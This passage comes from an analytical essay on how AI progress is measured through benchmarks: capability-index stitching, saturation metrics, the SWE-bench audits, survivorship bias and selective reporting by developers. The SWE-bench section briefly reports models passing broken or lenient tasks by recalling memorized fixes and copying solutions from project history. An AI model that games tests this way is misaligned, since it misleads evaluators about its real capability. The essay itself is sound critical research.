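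Lizka accepts that scores can roughly rank models and show when a model first manages something. But combining many benchmarks may not add much because they share biases, so 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth about three independent observations. One suggested bias is a selection effect. When existing tests can't distinguish similar models, people have more reason to build tests that can, and tasks then cluster around the level current models have reached.

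The objection casts doubt on the step from T to r, and on any comparison of r between two periods in which people used different tests. T itself is unaffected, since years are a good unit. If models took 2.3 years to get from 5% to 90% on a test, that is a fact about the world.

One reply to the skeptic is that the score curve supplies the missing units, because it converts every score to a common scale. Lewis objects that those units come from assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same S-shape once it is shifted and stretched. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% instead, and it fitted the data about equally well. Lewis thinks that swapping one standard curve for another would change details but not the broad picture. The skeptic's problem would also remain. With a straight line, T is (0.9 − s)/(αr) for a test that starts at a score s above zero, so T still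 depends on the product of the slope and the rate of progress and can't separate the two.

Agreement with a measure that has natural units would be a better answer. Lizka's examples include the time horizon, which the research group METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability scale and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models with both figures, and used the rest as a check. The R² was 0.85, against a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. Progress on both measures also seems to have sped up in 2024. The frontier rose by 0.35 units a year on the capability scale before April of that year and by 0.69 afterward, while the time horizon's doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four.

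Lewis doubts that the two measures are independent evidence of acceleration. METR's task set combines short software tasks with longer ones. If the longer tasks have a steeper slope, steady progress would appear to accelerate as models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. Something similar could have happened to the capability scale, because many new benchmarks in 2024 tested multi-step reasoning just as developers began to release models trained for it. He calls this far from conclusive. The same data would fit a real acceleration that both measures picked up correctly. He did not refit the index separately on older and newer benchmarks because he expected the result to be too noisy to mean much.

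Even with a natural unit such as time, there is a choice about what counts as an equal step. By the figures Lewis uses, the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. That increase was larger than all previous gains combined when counted in minutes, but it was about 1.3 doublings, which is a large step though not an absurd one. The measurements don't show which count is right for AI progress as a whole.

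A commenter on Lewis's essay pointed out that measuring temperature once posed the same problem, because different kinds of thermometer agreed only at the points where people had set them to agree. Scientists overcame it by improving theory and instruments together. Lewis makes a similar comparison but is less hopeful, mainly because AI has few equivalents of the freezing and boiling points of water against which to check a scale.

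The distortion may not matter for some purposes. One of Lizka's readers asked whether a line that has stayed straight on a distorted axis might still be a good guide to where it goes next. It might, if the aim is only to forecast the same measurement. For example, someone can estimate how long the next benchmark will last from how long the previous few did, without any theory of capability, as long as designers keep choosing similar margins and slopes.

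## When a benchmark stops being useful, and who drops it

The lifetimes calculated above end when the best model reaches 90%, but that cutoff is arbitrary. Top models can have nearly the same score well below 90%, and a large test can still distinguish between models that score above it. In practice, a benchmark's life ends when developers and analysts stop running it, and a high score is only one reason they stop.

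### Saturation, stagnation and mastery

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation without a human baseline. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, which may be because current models share a weakness or because the test is too noisy to rank them. A new kind of model can end stagnation but not saturation, since scores on a saturated benchmark have little room left to rise.

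A benchmark can still rank models that score above the human baseline, because their scores can differ. In 2022, the best system on the Visual Question Answering Challenge, which asks questions about pictures, scored 84.3% against a human baseline of about 80%. Some tasks, such as making a program run faster, have no obvious top score.

Saturation also doesn't prove that models have mastered the task. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the best score was 6.9% at release in 2021, and the top five models later scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Models may have mastered these problems, but Akhtar and colleagues also list the benchmark as contaminated, meaning some of its questions have probably leaked into training data.

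### An index of saturation

To measure how tightly the top models cluster, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores on a benchmark and compare the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance could produce. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of questions, then

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/n_eff]

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, and n_eff is the effective number of questions, √n by default. S is 1 when the first and fifth models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The paper calls saturation high when S is at least 0.7, a gap of at most about 0.6 standard errors, and very high when S is at least 0.9.

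The paper applies the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. Of these, 29 scored 0.7 or above, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or above. The index measures only how close together the top scores are, so a high value doesn't show that models have reached a benchmark's ceiling. It uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by construction. LiveBench, whose designers regularly refresh its questions, got an index of 0.99 even though its top scores were only about 79%. The paper describes this as stagnation.

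The choice of n_eff matters even more. Suppose that the best model scores 95% on a 500-question test and the fifth best scores 92%. The index then depends on how many questions the formula counts:

| Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.8 points | 0.09 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 22.4 (√500, the default) | 7.4 points | 0.41 | 0.85 | High |
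| 500 (the full test) | 1.6 points | 1.93 | 0.02 | Low |

With the default, the test appears to have lost much of its usefulness. With all 500 questions, the gap is 1.93 standard errors, just below the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance.

Akhtar and colleagues shrank the sample because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. At full size, the largest would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated. Still, treating 500 questions as 22 is a severe correction. The full count probably does overstate precision, since scores also vary for reasons other than the number of questions, such as the harness. But the models answer the same questions, which makes comparisons between them more precise than the formula assumes.

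The authors tested how much their choices matter. When they switched from √n to the full n, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks, or 11 of 60, kept the same label. They say that most changes were between neighboring labels. But of the five cases that they work through in detail, only LiveBench and Humanity's Last Exam move to a neighboring label, and the other three move two or three labels. In the last column below, the index uses their own figures with the full number of questions:

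| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | S with √n | S with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

MATH-500's rating drops from very high to low, although nobody doubts that models score near the top of it. So the index is a reasonable way to compare how saturated benchmarks are, but the claim that nearly half of them are saturated depends heavily on one setting.

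### Age, secrecy and the choice of benchmarks

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. The share with a high index was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, while the average index rose only from 0.51 to 0.60. In a regression that also included format and other properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the formula, because a test with more questions always gets a lower index for the same gap between models.

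Developers often keep test questions secret so that models can't memorize them. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private tests saturate more slowly, and they reject the idea that secrecy is enough. But only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, so the comparison could have missed a large benefit. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate for private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

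The 60 benchmarks were themselves a selective sample. The researchers found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports published by major developers between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept a benchmark from these reports only if it appeared in at least five of them and had up-to-date public scores. They later added a few benchmarks to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. The five-report rule makes sense for a study of widely used tests, but it leaves out any benchmark that developers tried a few times and abandoned. Some of those may have saturated almost at once, and on others models may have made so little progress that nobody wanted to report the scores. The study therefore doesn't show how often either happens.

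### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

The recent history of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, shows how these decisions are made. Each task gives a model an open-source Python project and a description of a problem that its maintainers once fixed, and hidden tests check whether the model's change works. Many of the tasks were faulty, so three engineers reviewed each task in a subset of 1,699, and OpenAI kept 500. It published these in August 2024 in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, and scores on them became standard in announcements of new models.

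By September 2025 models were scoring so highly on it that Scale AI released a harder replacement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). The same four models led on both tests but scored much lower on the new one.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the dataset were responsible, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In about a third of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one task's tests failed every solution without a function called `get_annotation`.

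That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. If no model could pass the faulty tasks, the ceiling would be about 84%, and a best score of 80.9% would be close to saturation. But models were passing some of them. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case the model's reasoning drew on its knowledge of a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description.

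The best model's score on the 418 tasks without a known fault depends on how many of the 82 faulty ones it passed. The score would be about 97% if it passed none of them, 89% if it passed 31, and 77% if it passed them all. So even after a careful audit, it remains uncertain whether SWE-bench Verified had saturated or only stagnated when OpenAI dropped it.

OpenAI's audit also covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was better suited to finding tests that reject correct work than tests that accept bad work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to check tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks it examined, including the two that OpenAI had used as its main examples. Removing the flawed tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. The agent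 also makes mistakes. In a check against faults that the maintainers of another benchmark had corrected themselves, 58% of its findings clearly matched one, though some of the rest may have been real faults that the maintainers had missed.

OpenAI had advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken (34.1%).

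No model could score 80.3% if a third of the tasks were impossible to pass. To reach that score, even a model that solved every sound task would have needed to pass at least 56 of the broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some of the broken tasks were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models were copying the correct solution from the project's history.

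### Why OpenAI dropped them and others didn't

A skeptic might suspect that OpenAI dropped tests on which its competitors were ahead, and the timing is consistent with this. In a table published by R&D World in June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, while four Anthropic models scored between 69.2% and 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark a month later. When Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark in its index with DeepSWE, OpenAI's coding system rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook one of Anthropic's.

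The faults seem to have been real all the same, since Artificial Analysis acted before OpenAI did and gave a different reason. But a developer can be right about a test's faults and still be selective about which tests it examines. A company whose model leads on a benchmark has less reason to spend months of engineers' time looking for errors in it. Across many benchmarks, this could remove the tests on which the most active auditors do badly, even if every audit is honest.

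Other organizations kept both tests for longer. Anthropic continued to publish scores on them, and by June 2026 its Mythos 5 model had reached 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified. The table in R&D World has no SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still shows results on 484 of the 500 tasks but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses that benchmark to chart coding progress since GPT-4o.

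The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, still used SWE-bench Verified as evidence of rapid progress, reporting a rise from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. Those figures are percentages of a human baseline, so they are much higher than the 80.9% that OpenAI gave as the best score a few months later. A reader who missed this difference might think that models had got worse.

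### The AI Index and tests that had stopped moving

The 2023 AI Index, an earlier edition of the same survey, left out some benchmarks because their scores had hardly changed. The researchers looked at each year's best result on some 50 benchmarks and published a little over 20. Vanessa Parli, a member of the steering committee, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) that most benchmarks showed minimal progress, "to the point we decided not to include some in the report". She did not say how many were left out for this reason. Her example of a slow year was ImageNet, an image recognition test, on which the best score was 91% in 2021 and rose by 0.1 points in 2022.

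Parli took the lack of movement in scores to mean saturation, with no real improvement left to make. That is plausible for ImageNet, where mislabeled pictures limit how high a score can go. It is less clear for a benchmark whose scores have stopped at 80% or 85%, because the cause could be either a ceiling in the benchmark or a weakness shared by that year's systems. The difference matters to anyone who uses the published benchmarks to judge the pace of progress.

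Suppose an analyst follows ten benchmarks for a year, converts the scores to units of capability, and drops any benchmark that shows no progress. The best model gains 0.55 units on each of eight benchmarks, and its scores on the other two don't change, so dropping those two raises the average gain from 0.44 units to 0.55. If the two unchanged scores are both 98%, 0.55 is the better estimate, because a model at 98% can improve a great deal with little change in its score. If they are both 40%, models had plenty of room to improve and didn't, so dropping the two benchmarks overstates progress by a quarter.

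### How the reason for dropping a test changes the record

When people drop a benchmark at its ceiling, the published scores show nearly all the progress, from a low score at launch to above 90%. Later scores would have been flat and hard to interpret anyway. But if people drop it while models are stuck halfway, the scores stop partway up, and later readers may assume the test went out of fashion. If nobody published the scores from the plateau, those readers will see only the rise before it.

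Dropping a stalled benchmark can also hide a later acceleration. Akhtar and colleagues point out that models which reason step by step or use tools have restarted progress on stalled benchmarks. Someone who had dropped such a benchmark would miss both the slow period and the jump that followed. Whether this raises or lowers estimates of progress overall depends on whether models eventually got past the obstacle, which can't be determined from the shortened record.

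SWE-bench Verified is an unusual case because some people dropped it and others didn't. A chart that ends with OpenAI's announcement shows a gain of six points in six months and looks like a plateau, but adding Anthropic's later results extends the gain by 14.6 points in about four months. Based on the score curve, capability rose nearly seven times as fast per month in the second period as in the first, whatever the benchmark's slope.

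Some of that jump may come from memorization. The blogger ddxgz quotes a footnote in which Anthropic says that its checks flagged signs of memorization in some SWE-bench problems, and that Claude Opus 4.7 still beat Opus 4.6 by a similar margin when those problems were excluded. ddxgz complains that Anthropic published neither the list of flagged problems nor the scores without them. Those scores would help separate real gains from recalled answers, especially on the tasks that OpenAI did not find faulty.

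Repairing a test avoids some of this trouble, as long as somebody reruns the older models on the corrected version. Epoch AI chose to repair FrontierMath in 2026, before models saturated its hardest tier. Repairing a test costs more than dropping it, and a developer that has already moved to another benchmark has little reason to pay for the repair.

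## Survivorship in the datasets that track AI progress

Most readers see only a chart or an index compiled after people have dropped some benchmarks. Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying only the cases that remained in view. A dataset on AI progress can have this bias because it contains only the benchmarks that people kept running and the compiler chose to include. To judge how much this distorts a trend, a reader needs to know how many benchmarks there were to begin with.

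### Most benchmarks drop out of sight

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues counted the computer vision and language processing benchmarks on Papers with Code, a public website that collected benchmark results from research papers. They found 3,765 benchmarks with at least one result, covering 947 tasks. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates, so about half had too little data for a trend line.

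The true total was higher, because Papers with Code missed most of the results it was meant to collect. Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They read 365 of these papers, and 14 reported a new best result, which implies about 290 such papers among all 7,595. Papers with Code had 95, or about a third. Since the estimate depends on only 14 papers, the share it captured could be from about a fifth to a half.

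The study then sorted benchmarks by the shape of their progress. An algorithm grouped 1,079 curves of best results over time. Of these, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before a jump. All these results predate ChatGPT, so the shares are a poor guide to today's tests. The shares are also subject to survivorship bias, because the algorithm used only curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year. That left 654 benchmarks, or 17% of the total. It excluded the fastest successes, such as a test that models mastered in six months, and the most complete failures, such as a test on which nobody beat the second result.

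In the study by Ott and colleagues, a flat curve may mean either saturation or stagnation. They scaled each curve to its own lowest and highest values, so a test whose best score stopped at 60% looks the same as one whose best score stopped at 99%. They add that a curve can also flatten because researchers lost interest.

Among datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% in language processing appeared in as many papers as all the others in that field combined. In computer vision, the figure was 21%. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 neglected ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, and none of the neglected ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a top university or company, compared with a fifth of the neglected ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a benchmark's survival depends partly on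 who made it and how they presented it.

Tracking only popular tests can bias a trend because those tests attract more attempts. When researchers build systems for one test at a time, more attempts mean more records, so a chart of popular tests shows how fast AI improved on the tests people worked on hardest. Popularity need not bias a trend by itself, since a leaderboard doesn't make the questions easier.

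### What became of Papers with Code

Meta, which owned Papers with Code, shut it down in July 2025. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) reports that the leaderboards are gone and that the address now leads to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Codesota offers itself as a replacement, but Coursera gives the same date.) Copies of the old data survive, including Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which has the tables of results. Other charts had depended on the site, such as *ImageNet* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), which took its image recognition scores from it.

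The closure cut off every benchmark on the same day, whether or not models were doing well on it, so it did not itself cause survivorship bias, but rebuilding the record might. Niels Rogge of Hugging Face, who posts as nielz_r, has been using AI agents to extract results from papers and build new leaderboards. So far he has covered only high-impact papers that he already knew to be state of the art. This is a sensible way to help people find the best current model, but a record that starts from famous successes will contain few of the benchmarks that stalled or that nobody took up, which made up a large part of the old record.

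### How current trackers choose their tests

Epoch AI began its collection with two tests that it runs itself: GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a set of competition problems. It explains that it chose them because they were convenient to run, not yet saturated and frequently used. As MATH Level 5 approached saturation, Epoch AI added a harder set of competition problems. Among tests that others run, it favors those with economically valuable tasks, rigorous scoring and wide use, especially if running them itself would cost too much.

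The same collection feeds Epoch AI's capability index, which now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Preferring unsaturated tests would make older models hard to place, so Epoch AI added 14 older benchmarks, 13 of them from 2022 or earlier, and took the scores from developers' own reports.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results. To counter this, it combines their figures with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. This works best for recent models, because most of the tests for older models rely on scores from developers.

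The list of tests also changes. Five benchmarks that Ho and colleagues listed in their 2025 paper are missing from the current index: CommonsenseQA 2.0, the Factorio Learning Environment, LiveBench, OSUniverse and Video-MME. Dropping stalled tests can make progress look faster, and LiveBench had stagnated. But its questions change, which makes old and new scores hard to compare and is a good enough reason to leave it out.

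Stanford HAI's best-known chart in the *AI Index Report 2026* covers only 11 benchmarks. It shows each year's best score as a percentage of a human baseline, so a test without a human baseline can't appear. The accompanying text describes the benchmarks as representing tasks that "can be structurally evaluated", a condition that many other tests also meet. By 2025 the best models were still below the human baseline on only two of the 11, software repair and computer use.

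The same edition reports weaker results on tests outside the chart. On ClockBench, the best model read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. Robots succeeded at 12% of real household tasks. ClockBench may be missing from the chart because it is new and has no earlier results to plot, but a reader who looks only at the chart would conclude that models match or beat people at nearly everything.

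Our World in Data's widely shared chart, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, shows 12 benchmarks that Kiela and colleagues chose for a 2023 blog post. Its data ends in 2023, and its editors last updated it in April 2024. What readers see therefore still depends on why Kiela and colleagues chose those 12 benchmarks.

The chart's scale hides where each test began. It sets a benchmark's first score to −100 and human performance to 0:

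plotted value = 100 × (score − human score)/(human score − first score)

Suppose people score 90% on two tests, and the first AI system scored 40% on one and 80% on the other. If a chart scales the gap between the first AI score and the human score to 100 points for each test, a gain of 5 percentage points raises the first line by 10 points and the second by 50. A small improvement can therefore produce a very steep line on a test where AI systems started close to human level.

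### How Epoch AI puts different tests on one scale

Ho and colleagues designed their method to avoid relying on any single test. It starts from a mostly blank table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They removed every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

Each model has an unknown capability, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty and slope. The software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and uses the score curve to predict every score in the table. It then adjusts all the unknowns together to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and real scores, with a mild penalty to discourage extreme values.

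Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction, so many sets of numbers would fit equally well. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the common-sense test, to 0, in addition to fixing its slope at 1. That leaves 253 unknowns to estimate from 1,324 scores.

Models that have taken more than one test hold the scale together. Suppose there are two tests, both with a slope of 4, and the older one has a difficulty of 0:

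| Model | Score on older test | Score on newer test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 0.00 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 0.55 |
| C | Not tested | 50% | 1.10 |

Model B scored 90% on the older test, which puts its capability 0.55 units above that test's difficulty. It scored 10% on the newer test, which puts it 0.55 units below that one, so the newer test's difficulty is 1.10. Model C scored 50% on the newer test, so its capability is also 1.10. Models A and C have no test in common, so the estimated gap between them, two years of frontier progress, depends entirely on model B's scores.

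An error in B's scores would therefore spread to C. If B's developer had found a way to get 95% on the older test, B's estimate would rise to 0.74, the newer test would look harder, and C's estimate would rise to 1.29. C would seem about four months further ahead, though its own score had not changed. In the real data, many models link each pair of neighboring tests, so one flattering score has much less effect. If developers tended to report good scores on older tests, that bias would be harder to average out.

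Epoch AI also rescales the scores before fitting so that random guessing counts as 0 and the highest score possible given a test's known errors counts as 1. In the first version of FrontierMath, 43% of the problems in the lower tiers were faulty, so a raw score of 28.5% counts as 50%. This assumes that no model gets credit for a faulty question, but models passed some of the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

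### The newest tests and the best settings

The scale is least reliable at the top. Ho and colleagues estimate that the hardest benchmarks are well beyond current models, but think these estimates are probably somewhat too high. Few models do well on a new test, so most of its scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. If model B had scored 2% on a newer test of 50 questions, the estimate of that test's difficulty would have depended on a single correct answer. If it had scored 0%, any sufficiently high difficulty would have fit.

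If the estimate of a new test's difficulty is too high, the first models to do well on it may look more capable than they are until more scores correct the estimate. The effect is probably modest at first, because the software minimizes errors in predicted scores, and when every model scores near zero, a large change in the test's estimated difficulty barely changes those predictions. The estimates change later because Epoch AI refits all models and tests together whenever it adds results, so a model's estimated capability can shift even if nobody has tested that model again.

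Epoch AI also takes each model's best result on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, with the stated aim of capturing the upper end of what a model can do. But the highest of several noisy results is too high on average. On a 500-question test where a model's true score is 50%, each result has a standard error of about 2.2 points from chance alone. If four settings were equally good, the best of four results would be at most about 2.3 points too high on average. With a slope of 4, that is around two weeks of frontier progress.

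Using each model's highest score across settings would make progress look slightly faster if newer models came with more settings, which seems likely now that developers let users choose how long a model reasons. The trend would not change if every model gained equally. The highest scores on different benchmarks may also come from different settings, so the index can describe a combination of settings that nobody could use at once.

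### What dropping benchmarks at random can detect

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depended on which benchmarks they included. They removed some of the benchmarks at random, refitted the scale and measured the rate of progress, repeating this 100 times. The median was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

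This is good evidence that no small group of tests produces the trend. It is not evidence that the whole collection is free of bias. As a simplification, suppose each benchmark gives its own estimate of the yearly rate of progress:

estimate from benchmark i = r + b + eᵢ

Here r is the true rate, eᵢ is the error specific to benchmark i, and b is the error that all the benchmarks share because of how people chose them. Averaging many benchmarks mostly cancels the individual errors but leaves b. If r were 0.40 and b were 0.15, the full set would give about 0.55, and random subsets would scatter around 0.55 as they do in the paper. The range from 0.43 to 0.64 would not contain the true rate.

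Random samples of the published antidepressant trials would fail in the same way. Each would show a success rate of about 94%, with no sign of the FDA's figure of 51%, because none could include an unpublished trial.

The main analysis uses only models from 2023 onwards because earlier data is sparse. When Ho and colleagues included the earlier models, the rate fell to 0.42 units a year, with a confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.46. This was a larger change than nearly all of the random subsets produced. Part of the difference is probably a real speed-up in 2024. The older data also contains only about 100 scores, so 0.42 is not necessarily the better figure. But the drop shows that a narrow range across random subsets is little guide to how much the estimate would change under a different rule for including data.

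Detecting a shared bias requires comparing groups of benchmarks that differ in the suspected cause. Ho and colleagues, for example, compared benchmarks that developers report with benchmarks that they don't. Such a comparison still misses any bias that affects both groups.

### Tests that cluster where models differ

Demand for tests that can tell current models apart may be one source of shared bias. These tests may cluster around the skills on which the models differ and around the level they have reached.

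Clustering by level makes estimates noisier across the gaps between clusters, because fewer scores determine those distances. Clustering by skill is a bigger problem because it can bias the trend. Suppose two skills matter equally, and models improve by 0.8 units a year at one and 0.2 at the other, for an average rate of 0.5. If four out of five tests measure the faster skill, a simple average over the tests gives 0.68, and random subsets of those tests will also give about 0.68.

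The stitching method does not correct this. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. How much a subject counts therefore depends on how many tests people happen to write on it. FrontierMath alone takes up four of the 59 places in the current index, because two groups of its tiers are each listed in an old and a corrected version. (A model with scores on both versions counts only under the corrected one.) Ho and colleagues also think their set of benchmarks was probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning.

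One weakness of the clustering argument is that designers also write tests that nearly every current model fails, such as Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2, which barely distinguished between models at launch. The direction of the bias is also unclear. Skills that models are improving at quickly may attract tests because models differ on them, but designers stop writing tests for skills that every model has mastered, so an index can also miss some of the fastest progress. Giving each subject a fixed weight, regardless of how many tests cover it, would show how much the clustering matters, though someone would still have to choose the weights.

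### The rate that Epoch AI now publishes

The current index uses a different scale from the paper's, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models not trained to reason this way improved by 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, with progress of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

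The size of a point is arbitrary, so the difference between 8 and 15 means more than either number. In the paper's estimates, GPT-5 was 0.68 to 0.84 units ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on which of two versions is used. On that basis, 14 points a year is roughly 0.48 to 0.59 units a year. Ho and colleagues found a higher rate, 0.69, for the period after April 2024, but the index has since gained many benchmarks and models, so the lower figure doesn't show that progress slowed.

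The newer trend starts with o1-mini, which scored 136.6, with a 90% confidence interval of 133.0 to 138.0. At 14 points a year, that interval spans about four months of progress. It covers uncertainty in the fit, given the benchmarks in the index, but not error from the choice of benchmarks.

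## Which results developers put in their announcements

Developers supply many of the scores in these datasets, especially for older models. They usually publish these scores in a blog post or press release when they launch a model, and they include only some of the many tests they could have run. Outsiders can't see the tests a developer ran but left out.

### What eleven developers highlighted in 2025

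Baack and colleagues copied out by hand every benchmark named in the main announcements of 139 model releases from 2025. The releases came from 11 major developers, four Chinese and seven American or European. They chose the developers using the list of notable models in Stanford's AI Index and a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. Of the 139 releases, 27 named no benchmarks, and the other 112 together named 231 different ones.

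Developers had few benchmarks in common. Most benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a test drawn from an American high-school mathematics contest, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analyzed. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers chose their tests independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time, and both include the fifteenth most common test less than 3% of the time.

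A simple count would favor the tests preferred by developers that release many models, so the study ranks benchmarks by a popularity score:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

The rankings differ a lot between groups of developers. Closed models are available only through the developer's service or its partners, while anyone can download open-weight models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Overall rank | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
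|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU | Questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 9 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
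| MMLU | Academic subjects | 10 | 14 | 8 | 35 | 6 |

Some of this fragmentation is harmless. The 139 releases include models that generate images, audio or video, and an image generator wouldn't be expected to report a programming score. Developers also wrote or helped write 36 of the benchmarks they ran on their own models, and rivals have less reason to adopt those. Other tests came out late in the year, when few releases remained. The 63.2% figure therefore means that readers could seldom compare two announcements directly, not that developers were avoiding comparison on 146 tests.

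Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators say it measures coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba has put it under instructions, post-training or text. Programming does take reasoning, but such flexible labels let a developer that wants a good reasoning score look for one among tests of science, mathematics and code.

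During the year, developers also highlighted mathematics, coding and general knowledge less often and featured more tests in which a model uses tools or plans a long task. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias or safety. Developers usually put those results in model cards, which are longer technical documents published alongside a model. Baack and colleagues left out model cards because they wanted to study what developers advertise to the public.

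A more important gap here is that the study records only the results developers highlighted, so it can't show which results they measured and held back. A developer that ran eight tests and published all eight would look the same in the dataset as one that ran 30 and published its best eight. Comparing announcements with model cards would reveal results that developers published but didn't advertise, though not results they never published.

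### Choosing eight tests out of thirty

The possible effect of such choices is easy to calculate. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and one developer runs both on 30 tests. The difference between their scores on each test is random, averaging zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. That spread is modest, since luck alone would produce about as much on a 500-question test where both models have a true score of 50% and their mistakes are unrelated.

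If the developer publishes only the tests on which its model does best, the average lead it can expect to show is

average lead = i × 3 points

where i is the average of the highest values in a sample of 30 from a standard normal distribution. It depends on how many tests the developer shows:

| Tests shown, out of 30 | i | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0 | 0 points |
| Best 20 | 0.53 | 1.6 points |
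| Best 15 | 0.78 | 2.3 points |
| Best 8 | 1.20 | 3.6 points |
| Best 4 | 1.55 | 4.7 points |
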